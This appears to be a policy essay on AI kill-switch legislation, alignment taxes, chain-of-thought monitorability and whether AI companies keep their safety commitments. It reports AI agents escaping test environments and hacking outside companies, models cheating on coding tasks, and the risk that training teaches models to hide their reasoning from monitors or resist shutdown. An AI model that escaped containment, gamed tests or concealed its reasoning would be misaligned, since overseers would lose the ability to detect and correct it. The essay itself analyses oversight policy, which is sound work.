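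A proportionate order might stop the model from sending commands to electrical equipment but leave its other services running. The developer would carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn affected customers and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check its compliance, visiting the site if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

The developer has 48 hours after receiving the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if there is no answer by then, the request counts as refused. The order stays in force during this process. The developer can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't settle whether the court could suspend the order while it considers the case, though appeals courts ordinarily have that power.

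The slowest step is the first one, reporting the incident. The developer has 15 days after learning of it to file a report, so unless somebody else reports it sooner, the Secretary might not hear about the blackout until two weeks later, when an emergency power would not be much use.

The exception for testing creates another gap. Anadolu Agency pointed out that the Hugging Face attack might not have triggered the law, because it began in an evaluation. The bill's definition of red-teaming (testing that deliberately attacks a system to find its flaws) requires a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the test was still going on.

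### A shorter bill in the Senate

As Kennedy described his AI Emergency Button Act on the Senate floor, it would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. This is closer to a social heuristic than Lieu's bill is, because a voter can repeat it after hearing it once.

On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned this down because another study could delay action.

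Paul's worry is largely about definitions. The House bill's financial thresholds would exclude nearly every doctor and small software company, though a clinic would still be affected if its software ran on a model that somebody else had to shut down. A rule as short as Kennedy's needs similar thresholds, which would make it longer. The objection ended only this attempt, and Kennedy can still seek a vote through other procedures, according to *ABD Senatosunda, 'yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu' yasa tasarısı talebi reddedildi* in the Turkish newspaper Sabah.

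### California's second attempt

Two days after Paul's objection, Newsom signed an order that brought the idea back to California. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) noted that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* cites agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months.

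The order itself required no company to build anything. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, after consulting the state's emergency office and national experts. Among other ideas, the agency had to assess the feasibility of a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent verification organisation checking regularly that it worked. (Such an organisation is an outside body licensed or designated to test whether a developer meets safety standards.)

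The agency's report is dated the day of that deadline, and Newsom released it two days later. It recommends that every large frontier developer have a tested plan for shutting its models down. Rob Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that developers would have to look for ways the plan could fail. For example, the model might resist or copy its weights elsewhere, or outsiders might get hold of the shutdown controls. The Arabic newspaper Al Bayan reports in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* that the plan would also involve cloud providers and cover training runs and agents as well as public services.

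State officials could order a stop themselves in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* lists further conditions:

- Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control.
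- They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
- The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.
- Officials would have to lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.
- The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

In the blackout, California would have had no reason to step in if the developer had switched the agent off as soon as the engineer called. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could still have issued an order, because an incident had occurred. California could, however, act before any incident if there was strong evidence that a disaster was coming. The report would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to California from 15 days to 48 hours, and Al Bayan reports a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks.

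The report accepts that officials would struggle to stop a model already running on independent servers. It also proposes a separate power to limit how much computing a company may devote to having AI systems do AI research.

Under Newsom's new proposals, size would again largely determine which developers are covered, so his 2024 objection applies to the proposals too. The conditions for an emergency order, however, depend on risk.

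### What could become law, and when

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. *AI Kill Switch Act*, an entry on the legislation-tracking website PolicyRisk, showed the House bill in committee at the end of August. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year. If his bill and Kennedy's haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

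California's legislature was due to return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January, told CalMatters he would move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". According to Wiblin, a law that California passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. In a special session, a simple majority would be enough, but the law would then take effect about three months after the session ended. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, though a bill that needs nearly all their votes may have to be weaker.

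Congress could still overrule the state by passing a federal law that displaces state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would hurt American competitiveness. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from that year's budget bill. Wiblin says people in Washington have told him that pre-emption is effectively ruled out for the rest of the current Congress, and he doubts that the next one will have the votes. He is campaigning for California's plan and doesn't name the people he spoke to, and their impressions could soon be out of date.

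Lieu's bill wouldn't settle the matter either, because it overrides state public-records laws to protect what companies tell the Secretary but has no clause that displaces state safety laws. If Congress and California both passed their proposals, a developer might receive two orders about the same model, perhaps one to slow it down and one to turn it off. The developer could usually satisfy both by obeying the stricter one. The more cautious government would then always decide what happens to the model, and a mistake by either government could take it offline.

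Wiblin thinks the courts are a bigger threat to California's plan than Congress is. He expects companies to claim that the law violates free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, and that the shutdown power denies them due process.

### Restraining the officials

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The House bill is fairly clear about who would trigger it and what it would turn off. It is less clear about when a shutoff would be justified, which matters most to people who fear that officials would abuse the power.

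Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a government switch over any communications technology is extraordinarily dangerous if somebody abuses it. He also raises concerns about free speech. Similar concerns arose in 2010, when legislators considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies. They abandoned it partly because central control could threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

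A hostile official could exploit the House bill's definitions. The bill's examples of lost control include a system that acts against the instructions of its "developer or operator" in a high-stakes setting. A government department that uses a model is arguably an operator. If the model refused one of the department's instructions because its developer had designed it to refuse, a Secretary could try to label the refusal a loss of control. A court might well reject that reading, but only after the order had taken effect.

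The power to suspend accounts is also broad, because companies would have to be able to block any account the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's own terms of service. After a real incident, an official could demand the suspension of accounts that had little to do with it. The main protection against this is the requirement that orders be proportionate, and the Secretary would be the first to judge whether they are.

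Supporters can reply that the bill gives nobody in government direct access to a company's servers. An official who gave an improper order would need the company's staff to carry it out, so some of them would know about it, and Congress would receive a report. These safeguards make secret abuse difficult, but they do less to prevent open abuse by an official who believes, or claims to believe, that the danger is real.

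California's terms better answer the main objection to the rule, which Salamon's "designated driver" also answers. An official would find it harder to use the power as a political weapon if they had to produce compelling evidence, show that the company had failed to act, and lift the order when the danger passed. The House bill could adopt these conditions without losing much. As written, it sets no end date for an order, so it could also make every order expire, perhaps after seven days unless a judge extends it.

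### Stopping first and going to court later

Both the House bill and the California report would let an order take effect before a judge had considered it. A court can't easily undo the harm from a mistaken order, and the House bill offers no compensation.

The smallest company the House bill covers earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. It would lose nearly $10 million in revenue if a mistaken full shutdown lasted the seven days allowed for reconsideration. A company that earns $50 billion a year would lose about $960 million over the same period, not counting losses to hospitals, banks and other customers.

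Delaying a shutdown can cost more than ordering one. California law treats a single event that does $1 billion in damage as a catastrophe. If officials had to choose between shutting down the larger company for a week and doing nothing, and money were the only concern, the shutdown would be worth ordering only if they thought a $1 billion disaster was more than 96% likely without it. A one-day full shutdown would be worth ordering at a probability of roughly 14%, and a narrower order that cost the company 5% of its revenue for the week would be worth ordering at about 5%.

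This favours letting officials act first, as long as they start with narrow measures and a judge reviews the case within a day or two. The June export controls met neither condition. They were written narrowly but became a full shutdown because nobody had checked whether Anthropic could tell foreign users from American ones.

### Would a mandate have helped?

Thierer also expects companies to meet the government's requirements and stop there instead of competing to be safer, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". As an example of how regulation can block useful services, he points to drones that deliver blood in parts of Africa, a service that American rules prevent in the United States.

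The drone comparison doesn't fit well, because neither Lieu nor Kennedy would make companies get approval before releasing a model. The worry that companies will do only the minimum is more serious. The House bill would make CISA's detailed shutdown standards voluntary and guarantee an inspection only after an emergency order. A company could comply on paper with controls it had never tested outside working hours. California's report addresses this by having outsiders test the controls continually. One supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu expects competition to continue anyway, because developers that can stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. That seems plausible for banks and hospitals, which have their own reasons to ask for a working off switch.

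The House bill's text is timestamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so Lieu's staff had a draft before the public knew about it. This counts against Reason's description of the bill as a possible knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. Other incidents have also come to light since. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites further unauthorised hacks by advanced models, and by November Newsom's office had counted dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited outside platforms.

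Thierer argues more convincingly that the system, by most accounts, did what it was directed to do and found security flaws along the way, rather than refusing to be turned off. OpenAI could have stopped the run that its monitoring flagged in June but chose not to, so a law requiring only a kill switch, like Kennedy's, would probably have changed nothing.

A power to order a stop might have helped, but only if officials had known about the warning. Under the House bill, they would have had no right to be told for up to 15 days, and perhaps no right at all if the activity counted as structured testing. California's proposals for faster reporting and for independent evaluators with continuing access to the developers address this gap more directly than the emergency power that drew headlines for the report.

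## Why do some safety practices spread without a mandate?

Developers already take many safety measures that no law requires, and they neglect others that would take very little effort. Staff at Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, have suggested a simple model in which a laboratory adopts a safety technique if the pressure to adopt it is greater than the inconvenience of using it.

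Pressure to adopt a safety practice can come from a company's leaders and employees, as it does when companies spend money on animal welfare or reducing pollution. Customers, investors and journalists can add to that pressure. A mandate adds the threat of punishment.

Inconvenience includes more than money. A technique might produce an equally good model and still require:

- different technology, such as training code in Haskell, a programming language less prone to bugs than Python, when all the existing libraries are in Python
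- a more complicated process, with more parts that can go wrong
- work the company dislikes or does badly (machine-learning researchers tend to avoid methods that involve managing human labellers)
- independent testers whose objections the company takes seriously.

On this model, a company may lack a safeguard because it didn't care, because it cared somewhat but found the safeguard too much trouble, or because the safeguard would have made its product uncompetitive. If the company didn't care, a modest campaign by its own staff might be enough. If the safeguard was too much trouble, researchers can help by making the technique easier to use. If the safeguard would lose the company customers, even strong pressure on that one company may fail. The model is more useful for working out what to change than for explaining past decisions, because it doesn't quantify pressure or inconvenience and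 so can fit almost any decision.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, divides the cost of safety into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A safety practice has a performance tax if it makes the model worse at something. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, to follow instructions, and it did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of translation and question answering. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in.

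Leike measures this tax by how much extra computing a company needs to get the old performance back. If it must generate two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it must generate four answers for a tenth of its tasks, it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times as much computing, so the tax is 30%. (Leike gives this second figure as 40%, but a reader of his post worked it out as 30%.)

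A development tax is the effort and expense of making a model safer, including researchers' time and payments to the people who rate its answers. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of this cost didn't depend on the model's size, so the same work would take up a smaller share of a larger model's budget.

A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. OpenAI took about nine months to put GPT-3 through this process, but later needed only about three because it could reuse data and code. Leike doesn't expect these time savings to continue automatically, since more capable models will eventually need new techniques.

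Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through a programming interface can easily switch. He gives the example of DALL·E 2, an image generator OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards that blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and became more widely used. The products also differed in other ways, as Leike acknowledges, so the example is weak evidence that the safeguards made DALL·E 2 less popular.

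### How training on human feedback spread

Training on human feedback overcame all three taxes. In the usual version, people write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the language model to imitate those answers. People then compare several of the model's own answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly.

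Training a language model on human feedback involves managing a lot of human labellers, which researchers supposedly dislike, but companies did it anyway because the product was so much better. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In OpenAI's evaluations, people preferred InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had worked examples to follow. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, so for them the safety practice improved performance.

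The major developers all adopted some form of the method, though no law required it. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists human preference data among the model's training material.

Some alignment researchers hope to repeat this success. They argue that if a technique makes models both safer and more capable, companies will adopt it to compete, so researchers should look for more techniques with a negative tax. Another of their examples is rewarding a model for each sound step of its reasoning as well as for the final answer. They credit this with making OpenAI's o1 better than earlier models at both solving problems and resisting attempts to get around its safeguards. But OpenAI's public documents didn't confirm that the company had trained o1 this way.

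Critics reply that the negative tax comes from combining training for helpfulness with training to avoid harm. A company could tell its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm, and customers would probably like the result at least as much, since they often complain about refusals. If so, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests would still have a cost. Human ratings also only teach a model to avoid harm that raters can recognise, so they may conceal other faults. If a model writes excellent code with a well-hidden security flaw, raters will give it a high score.

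Another objection, which I think is right, is that techniques can improve both safety and performance without making safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. This limits what the example of human feedback can prove. Companies had a commercial reason to adopt the parts of the method that customers could notice, but they have less reason to pay for protection against flaws that neither customers nor raters can see.

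### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal what a model is trying to do. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack knew that agents had recognised the company as out of scope because the agents had written this down. During one of OpenAI's training runs, a monitor that could read a model's reasoning was much better at catching it cheating on programming tasks than a monitor that saw only its actions and outputs.

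The developer can easily spoil this evidence. If it penalises a model for writing "I'll fake the test result" in its reasoning, the model may learn to fake the result without writing that down. A simple precaution is to base rewards on the model's answers and actions, never on its reasoning.

A developer that does this loses a way to improve the reasoning directly, and protecting readability more generally may mean rejecting a more efficient design. The business magazine Inc. Russia, reporting on OpenAI's research, says that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a more powerful model that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests. The developer benefits from being able to investigate its own agents, but if monitoring stops an agent from attacking a stranger's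 server, the stranger benefits more.

Companies have nevertheless moved towards a shared norm of keeping models' reasoning readable. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) asked developers to consider how their decisions affect that readability. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were among its co-authors. Six months later, Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended that developers, all else equal, avoid training reasoning to "look nice". The forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

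The forum suggests that a developer might turn down a change that would make its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. But it also says that other considerations may override this advice, for example if training the reasoning improves safety in some other way, so each company decides for itself how to apply the norm. The public can't check the reasoning either, because the forum declines to recommend that companies publish it, on the grounds that this might create pressure to clean it up.

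*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a "tentative industry consensus" that readable reasoning is worth preserving. Shah and Farquhar work on safety at Google DeepMind and give their own team some of the credit, so they aren't neutral. OpenAI has made adoption easier by releasing tests that other developers can use to report how readable their models' reasoning is.

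### What happened inside the companies

Companies that agreed with the norm did not always follow it. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it does not train against its models' reasoning, with two exceptions. It had filtered some training data using software that had access to earlier models' reasoning. And in about 8% of training episodes, a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the software that assigns rewards. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

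Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other lapses. One error exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Anthropic also exposed the reasoning of the earlier Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

Redwood estimates that staff could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random training episodes. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance of a sample that size missing it is about one in 4,000. The smaller error affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood thinks one person could have set up a process in a couple of weeks that would have caught most such errors before training, though it admits that it is speculating about what happened inside the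 company.

If that estimate is even roughly right, the alignment tax was tiny, and the more likely obstacle was a lack of pressure. Redwood notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning to argue that its models were safe, so keeping the reasoning readable wasn't a top priority.

Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI later built a tool to search its past training runs and found that it had made the mistake too. Some of its graders had seen models' reasoning, including in 1.5% of the samples in GPT-5.4 Thinking's affected runs. OpenAI concluded that this probably did little damage. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have raised. It still gives perhaps a 3% chance that the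 error taught the models to stop mentioning something alarming, such as a desire for power. OpenAI's tests could easily miss such a rare change.

The same review warns against focusing too much on this one precaution, because a company could keep every grader away from a model's reasoning and the reasoning could still reveal little. The model can learn unreadable ways of reasoning by training on earlier models' text, and rewards for its answers can also change how it reasons.

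Readable reasoning may also be getting harder to preserve. In March 2026, OpenAI found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent. Better models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and some kinds of training give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, since a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to hide anything.

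Training may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that made models' reasoning a better guide to their behaviour, including on three safety tests. It leaves open whether the method works with concise reasoning, which matters commercially because longer reasoning costs more. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* object to relying on readable reasoning because "detection is not prevention". Even if a monitor caught every problem, somebody would still have to act on what it found.

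Legal scholars have begun to argue that the choice shouldn't be left to companies. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI must not be made more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinise.

### Why two companies might both skip a safeguard

Suppose two companies are deciding whether to adopt a safeguard that costs each adopter $6 million a year. A serious incident would hurt both companies, because customers would lose trust in the whole industry. Each adoption makes an incident less likely, which saves each company $4 million a year on average. The table shows how much each company gains or loses in a year, compared with neither adopting.

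| | B adopts | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gains $2 million, B gains $2 million | A loses $2 million, B gains $4 million |
| **A skips** | A gains $4 million, B loses $2 million | Neither gains anything |

If B adopts, A makes $4 million by skipping and only $2 million by adopting. If B skips, A breaks even by skipping and loses $2 million by adopting. Either way, A makes $2 million more by skipping, and so does B. Both therefore skip and break even, although each would make $2 million if both adopted.

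A penalty of more than $2 million for skipping the practice makes adopting it the better choice, whatever the rival does. With a penalty of $3 million, a company whose rival adopts makes $1 million by skipping and $2 million by adopting. If its rival skips, it loses $3 million by skipping and $2 million by adopting. Both companies therefore adopt, and neither pays the penalty. With a penalty of exactly $2 million, they would have no reason to prefer either choice.

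More generally, if the safeguard costs its adopter *c*, saves the adopter *b*, and an inspector catches a fraction *p* of the companies that skip it, the fine has to exceed

(*c* − *b*) / *p*.

If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine in this example has to be more than $8 million.

Competition makes the necessary penalty larger. Suppose the safeguard makes a product slower, so a company that adopts it also loses $5 million in profit to a rival that skips it. Skipping is now $7 million better than adopting, whatever the rival does, so the penalty has to exceed $7 million. But if both companies adopt the safeguard, neither loses customers to the other, so a company might support a mandate for a safeguard it wouldn't adopt alone. Leike describes this situation when he says that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford significant alignment taxes unless somebody enforces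 universal standards.

Customers can make a safety practice worth adopting even without a penalty. In the original example, they would have to pay an adopter more than $2 million extra for a safer product. Training on human feedback brought in enough business to make adoption worthwhile.

The companies could also watch each other. If A expects B to drop the safeguard permanently as soon as A does, skipping it gains A $2 million this year but costs A $2 million in every later year. Those losses might be enough to make both companies keep the safeguard if each could see whether the other had. But a rival can't see whether a company's graders read its models' reasoning, and the companies themselves took months to find out. Voluntary promises are also easy to withdraw, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest developers have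 weakened some of theirs.

### Which rules need a mandate

The same comparison of private costs and benefits can be applied to the five candidate rules.

| Rule | What the developer gains | Where a mandate is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded objectives | Little, if the bound reduces performance | For most bounds, once inspectors can check them |
| Operating limits | Protection for its own money, code and customers | For limits that mainly protect strangers |
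| Shutoff capability | Sales to customers who want a working off switch | For realistic drills, and for stops that cost revenue |
| Outside testing before release | Some reassurance for customers | For most testing, because it delays release |
| Incident reporting | Very little, and it may invite lawsuits | For nearly all reporting |

A rule that sets operating limits for AI agents can need a mandate for some limits but not others. A company that caps its coding agent's spending at $50 protects its own bank account, so it needs little encouragement. Blocking the agent's internet access protects other people's servers but makes the agent less useful, so the company has less reason to do it.

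Incident reporting has the strongest case for a mandate, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed their training errors voluntarily. Redwood welcomed their openness, but Anthropic's disclosure also led to an article with "inadequate processes" in the title. A company that kept quiet about the same error would have avoided that criticism.

It is less clear whether bounded objectives would spread without a mandate. A short training horizon can stop an agent from learning to cheat, and developers may adopt it because customers want programs that work. Stronger bounds would probably need a mandate, since Google DeepMind's researchers expect them to reduce performance on every kind of task. But inspectors can't yet read a language model's objective, so *p* in the formula for the fine would be close to zero, and no realistic fine would be large enough to deter violations.

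Inspectors could much more easily check whether a developer keeps a model's written reasoning out of its rewards. Redwood suggests taking random training episodes, changing only the written reasoning, and seeing whether the reward changes. Inspectors could do this without understanding how the model thinks. Keeping reasoning out of rewards may not be enough to keep it readable, so a legislator could start by requiring developers to run the check and publish the result, while letting them explain any exceptions.

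## Do AI companies keep the safety rules they set themselves?

Most of the largest AI developers have published frontier safety policies. Under these policies, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Following such a policy is more demanding than keeping a model's reasoning readable, because the company may have to delay a product or stop building it.

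METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the main terms of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training to create a known threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the laboratory engineering without human intervention. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

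To apply such a policy, a company has to choose its thresholds, test the model hard enough to find out what it can do, and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The words "meaningfully" and "sufficiently" leave much of that last decision to judgment. An if-then commitment therefore works partly as a standard, even though it looks like a rule, because it sets the question in advance but leaves much of the answer until later.

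The developers xAI and Magic rely more on numerical test scores, which are easier to check. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that xAI had no procedure linking its thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, so a model could exceed a threshold without xAI having to do anything.

### Who can enforce a policy inside the company

A company's leaders can make a safety policy a mandate for their staff, because they can punish anyone who breaks it. For instance, they can require a committee to approve the test results before anyone releases a model, and dismiss staff who bypass the committee. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm.

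For a chief executive, safety rules the company sets itself are closer to a promise than a binding rule, because executives may be able to override them. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power. The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

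*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a definition of accountability that requires other people to be able to see what someone does, and a competent body to be able to demand reasons and impose consequences. Managers can do all of this to an engineer, but outsiders usually can't do it to a company that breaks its own policy unless a law gives them the power. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and judges voluntary commitments to have the weakest design. He includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. He notes that the ratings are his own judgement.

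### Who has a policy, and what the policies share

The best available count of AI companies with published safety policies is twelve. METR listed them in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also gave the number as twelve in its March 2026 revision. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June and found no full policy at the three Chinese companies and one French company in its sample that weren't on METR's list.

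METR also recorded which elements each policy contains.

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
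| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The companies agree most on measures that let them keep developing and releasing models. According to METR's lists, only six policies contain conditions for halting both release and development, and Cohere's contains neither. The lists record only whether a policy contains an element, so a vague condition for stopping counts the same as a precise one.

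The policies also cover different risks. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Cohere's policy deals with more everyday harms such as malware and discriminatory outcomes.

Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety policy when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. All twelve of the companies with policies are among those twenty, a compliance rate of 60%. That is poor for a promise that a company could keep, at a minimum, by writing a document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework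 for AI that runs on its devices.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Researchers have checked an earlier set of promises in more detail. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024.

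The commitments covered:

- testing models by attacking them, with both staff and outsiders taking part
- sharing information about risks with governments and other companies
- protecting model weights
- paying outsiders who report flaws
- marking AI-generated images and sound
- publishing reports on what models can do and how safe they are
- research on risks to society
- using AI to address major social problems.

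The commitments were often too vague to score, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned one point for an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and none otherwise. For "empower trust and safety teams", it had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or some authority to act.

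Two of the researchers each scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator independently. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports, so each company could control its score by choosing what to publish.

| Company | Indicators met (of 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
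| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

The average was 53.3%. (The paper's list puts Adobe at 36.7%, but this looks like a misprint, because the averages it reports work out only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure can be right, because the average would be 20.8% even if the other five companies had each scored two-thirds. The next weakest area was payments to outsiders who report flaws, at 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping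 citizens understand the technology.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise the models. The 92.2% average for marking AI-generated content is misleadingly high, because companies that make no images or sound got the points automatically. Among the eight companies that make them, the average was 83.9%.

A zero in this study means that a company published no adequate evidence of keeping a commitment, though it may have kept it without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting required publication, and companies have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their weights. But at least one company met each indicator for weight protection through its published documents, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Some signatories largely don't develop models and had few weights to protect.

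The scoring was generous in other ways. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business already fitted the promises better. If so, a company could have scored well by continuing what it already did. None of the eight commitments asked a company to stop training or withhold a model, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a company would keep a promise to do either.

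### The latest grades

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on more recent conduct, including their plans for stopping. In results published in July 2026, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Change in overall grade since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
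| Anthropic | C+ | B- | None |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Down from C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | None |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Up from D |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Down from D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | None |
| xAI | F | D | Down from D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Down from D |
| Mistral | F | F | Not graded before |

The reviewers thought the published policies had "weak teeth". Some lacked measurable thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Companies got their lowest grades, none above a D+, for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

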